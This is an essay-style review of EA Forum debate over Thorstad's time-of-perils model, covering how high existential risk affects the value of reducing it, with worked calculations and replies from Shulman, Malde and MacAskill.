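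The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, held from 17 to 23 August 2026, invited replies to DiGiovanni's argument that impartial altruists cannot justify preferring any act to another based on their total consequences. It drew 76 essays, but the judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Commenters disagreed about whether the choice between giving $100 to a shrimp welfare charity and torturing one's family and friends is a counterexample to the argument.

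## Whether high existential risk weakens the case for reducing it

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that, across a range of models, projects known to lower existential risk tend to matter less the higher the risk is, although it seems natural to expect the opposite. He wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute in March, building on a model by Toby Ord, and adapted it for the Forum on 12 August. His argument was aimed at people who believe both that existential risk is very high, at around 20% a century, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

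### The value of one safer century

In the simplest version of the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

If r is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. Multiplying v by each of these probabilities and adding the results gives v(1 − r)/r, or 4v. If r were 0.1%, the total would be 999v.

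Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If f is 10% and r is 20%, it rises by two percentage points, from 80% to 82%.
2. Survival is worth v for this century plus 4v for the centuries after it, which makes 5v. The general formula is v/r.
3. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r, which equals fv. In this example, that is 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v.

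The project's value does not depend on r, the risk per century. When r is higher, the project removes more risk, but the future it protects is shorter by the same proportion. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century.

High risk seems to weaken the case for reducing it even more if we measure projects by how many percentage points of risk they remove. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

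### What a time of perils changes

Thorstad then relaxed the assumptions to see whether the value of reducing risk would become astronomical. The same 10% cut is worth 0.5v if each century's value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth about 0.56v, and cutting it by 90% would be worth 45v.

The time of perils hypothesis makes a much larger difference. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. The safe period, if humanity reaches it, can be expected to last about 10,000 centuries. Humanity has a 64% chance of reaching it, so the future is worth about 6,400v today. Raising this century's chance of survival from 80% to 82% increases that value by one fortieth, or about 160v.

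The table gives the value of the same 10% cut, in multiples of v, for other lengths of the dangerous period and other levels of risk after it.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the risk has to fall soon, by a lot, and stay low. If one century in every hundred were again as dangerous as this one, the safe period would last fewer than 500 centuries on average, rather than 10,000.

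If the dangerous period is short, however, a high risk strengthens the case for reducing it. With a risk of 2% in each of the two dangerous centuries, the 10% cut would be worth about 20v, an eighth of its value when the risk is 20%. A commenter on the Forum post made this point against Thorstad's claim that optimists about current risk should be more eager than pessimists to reduce it. By the commenter's calculation, if the risk is one in six per century, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable if the dangerous period lasts less than 600 years.

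### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad examined two reasons to expect safety that do not rely on AI, one of which was space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next hundred years, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. Thorstad doubted that settlers on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligent AI or an engineered pandemic.

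The other was a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad thought this was among the best arguments available. But consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. Thorstad set aside the question of whether superintelligent AI would make humanity permanently safe, but said that it became more important if the other arguments failed.

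Another contest entry, *The discount rate is not zero* by Thomaaas, gave three reasons to expect continuing danger: old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. Thomaaas assumed a long-run risk of one in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century, and calculated that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied by defending the time of perils in a comment of 2 September, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page later quoted. He expected cheap detection and sterilization to protect people from biological threats, and space settlement and local production to help societies survive disasters. He also expected aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, to block hostile AI, and thought AI systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.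 Shulman thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching such a stable state. He wrote that Thomaaas's argument required more than 99% confidence that humanity would not reach one.

Shulman also cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible rate dominates the average over long periods. Suppose the long-run risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a century. Humanity would last about 10,000 years in the first case and a million in the second, for an average of 505,000 years. A 50% chance that the risk never falls to the lower level therefore cuts the expected length of the future by only about half.

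One commenter doubted that aligned AI could stop hostile AI reliably enough, and suggested that this danger alone might pose a 1–5% risk per century. The reply, evidently from Shulman, was that aligned systems would already control the available energy and vastly outnumber any rogue system. That is plausible if the first very powerful systems are aligned and governments can verify that they are. Much of Shulman's case for lasting safety therefore depends on AI, the one route to it that Thorstad had left open.

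### Survival as evidence, and small probabilities

In Thorstad's thread, a commenter objected that a civilization that survives 79 centuries has probably faced a low risk all along. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century, our best estimate today is about 10%. If humanity survives ten more centuries, that estimate should fall to about 2%, even though the true risk never changed.

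This is a good objection to assuming that our estimate of the risk will stay constant, but it does not make risk reduction more valuable. A 10% cut is worth 0.1v whether the risk is permanently 20% or permanently 0.1%, because r cancels out. The longtermist argument requires a single world that is dangerous now and safe later. Another participant warned against crediting a project with both the catastrophes it prevents in permanently dangerous worlds and the long futures of permanently safe ones.

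Longtermists do not need to be confident that we live in a time of perils. Thorstad conceded in the comments that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would often give reducing existential risk astronomical value. This requires a better future than any in the table, since a millionth of 160v is trivial. But he argued that few quantities rise, fall to almost nothing and then stay there forever, so without a positive argument for the hypothesis, we should perhaps give it less than a one-in-a-million chance. He also wanted to combine this doubt with others, such as whether the future will be good, to remove most of the zeros from the longtermist's estimate.

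A commenter answered that existential risk must have been low for most of human history, so its recent rise is already a surprise, and a return to normal is not obviously stranger than a permanent increase. Someone else pointed out that if large changes are rare, or if risk oscillates slowly, we should expect the danger to persist. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation, but still thought these arguments justified at most about 99.9% confidence that risk would stay high. That seems right, because general patterns in how quantities change are too weak as evidence about the future of civilization to support odds of a million to one.

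### Whether the priority survives constant risk

A commenter whom Thorstad addressed as Mark suggested that the present century might have less than a billionth of the value of later ones, because humanity uses so little of the Sun's energy. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. But if each century after that is a billion times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about ten million times the value of the present century.

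Thorstad replied that he had not considered growth that rises steeply and then levels off, and he encouraged Mark to work it out. Elsewhere in the thread, he had calculated that the cut in risk would be worth about 60v if value grew with the cube of time. The simple model's modest figures therefore depend on slow growth as well as constant risk, though a billionfold increase within a thousand years is very speculative.

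Even without such growth, reducing extinction risk could be as cost-effective as funding global health. A stable population of 11 billion implies about 12.5 billion births a century, so 5v represents roughly 62 billion lives. A billion-dollar programme would then match the best health charities if it cut the probability of extinction by one in 250,000. That is 1,600 times the cut needed under Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of future lives. Some programmes may achieve it, but donors would need much better evidence that they work.

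### Malde on existential security

No 2022 reply from Malde to Thorstad or Thomaaas has turned up. His nearest dated statement is in his March 2021 post, where he calls for lasting reductions in existential risk. That is a stronger condition than Thorstad's model requires. In the 160v example, the project lowers the risk for only one century. The safety that follows has to last, but it can have a cause other than the project.

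Malde returned to the subject years later, when MacAskill compared surviving this century with improving the future if we do survive. Writing as JackM, Malde objected that surviving the century is "not enough". Without existential security, he wrote, humanity is still on track to go extinct eventually and lose a huge amount of value. He added that if survival means reaching existential security, humanity may have much more room to improve its chances than MacAskill supposed.

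The time of perils model supports Malde on this point. If existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a 64% chance of reaching safety. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the chance of reaching safety is only 11%, so there is far more to gain by raising it.

MacAskill gave three answers:

- High long-run risk reduces the value of both goals equally, so it does not affect the comparison between them.
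- Work on long-run risk might be better than either, but it would probably resemble work on improving the future, such as making human decisions wiser.
- The future is probably very long if humanity survives the next century. For this he quoted Shulman's 2022 comment.

His first answer is correct in Thorstad's model. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the expected value of the future by one fortieth, as does making every future century one fortieth better. This holds whether the future is worth 4v or 6,400v. But this answer only compares two longtermist goals. Someone choosing between either goal and bed nets still needs to know how much the future is worth, which only MacAskill's third answer addresses.

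Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that if humanity survives superintelligent AI, which he took to include both aligning it and preventing a permanent dictatorship, the AI can probably work out how to keep humanity safe. If he is right, getting through the transition to advanced AI is nearly the same as reaching existential security, and Malde's distinction matters much less. Malde does not appear to have replied further.

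In another exchange, someone argued that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly run, and so less likely to flourish afterwards. Malde replied that the relevant question is how likely a world is to flourish once it has achieved existential security. This is a fair correction, because a world that has made itself permanently safe is probably better coordinated than one that has narrowly escaped disaster.

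Malde thus agreed with Thorstad that reducing risk today has astronomical value only if safety lasts, but he had said something similar before Thorstad's paper appeared. He did not attack the model, argue that the risk will fall, or try to show that reducing it would still be a priority if it does not. In a separate comment he wrote that our concern about existential risk should be proportional both to its level and to how much a catastrophe would destroy. If the risk is constant, however, doubling it halves what a catastrophe would destroy, so the product of the two is always v.

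Posting as JKM, he also said that existential risk could be fairly high and is rising as humanity becomes more technologically powerful. He nevertheless agreed with MacAskill that work towards the best possible future is almost certainly more neglected than work on reducing the risk. But if the risk keeps rising, the future he wants to improve will probably be short, so the value of his preferred work depends on the risk eventually falling to a low level just as much as the value of work on extinction does.
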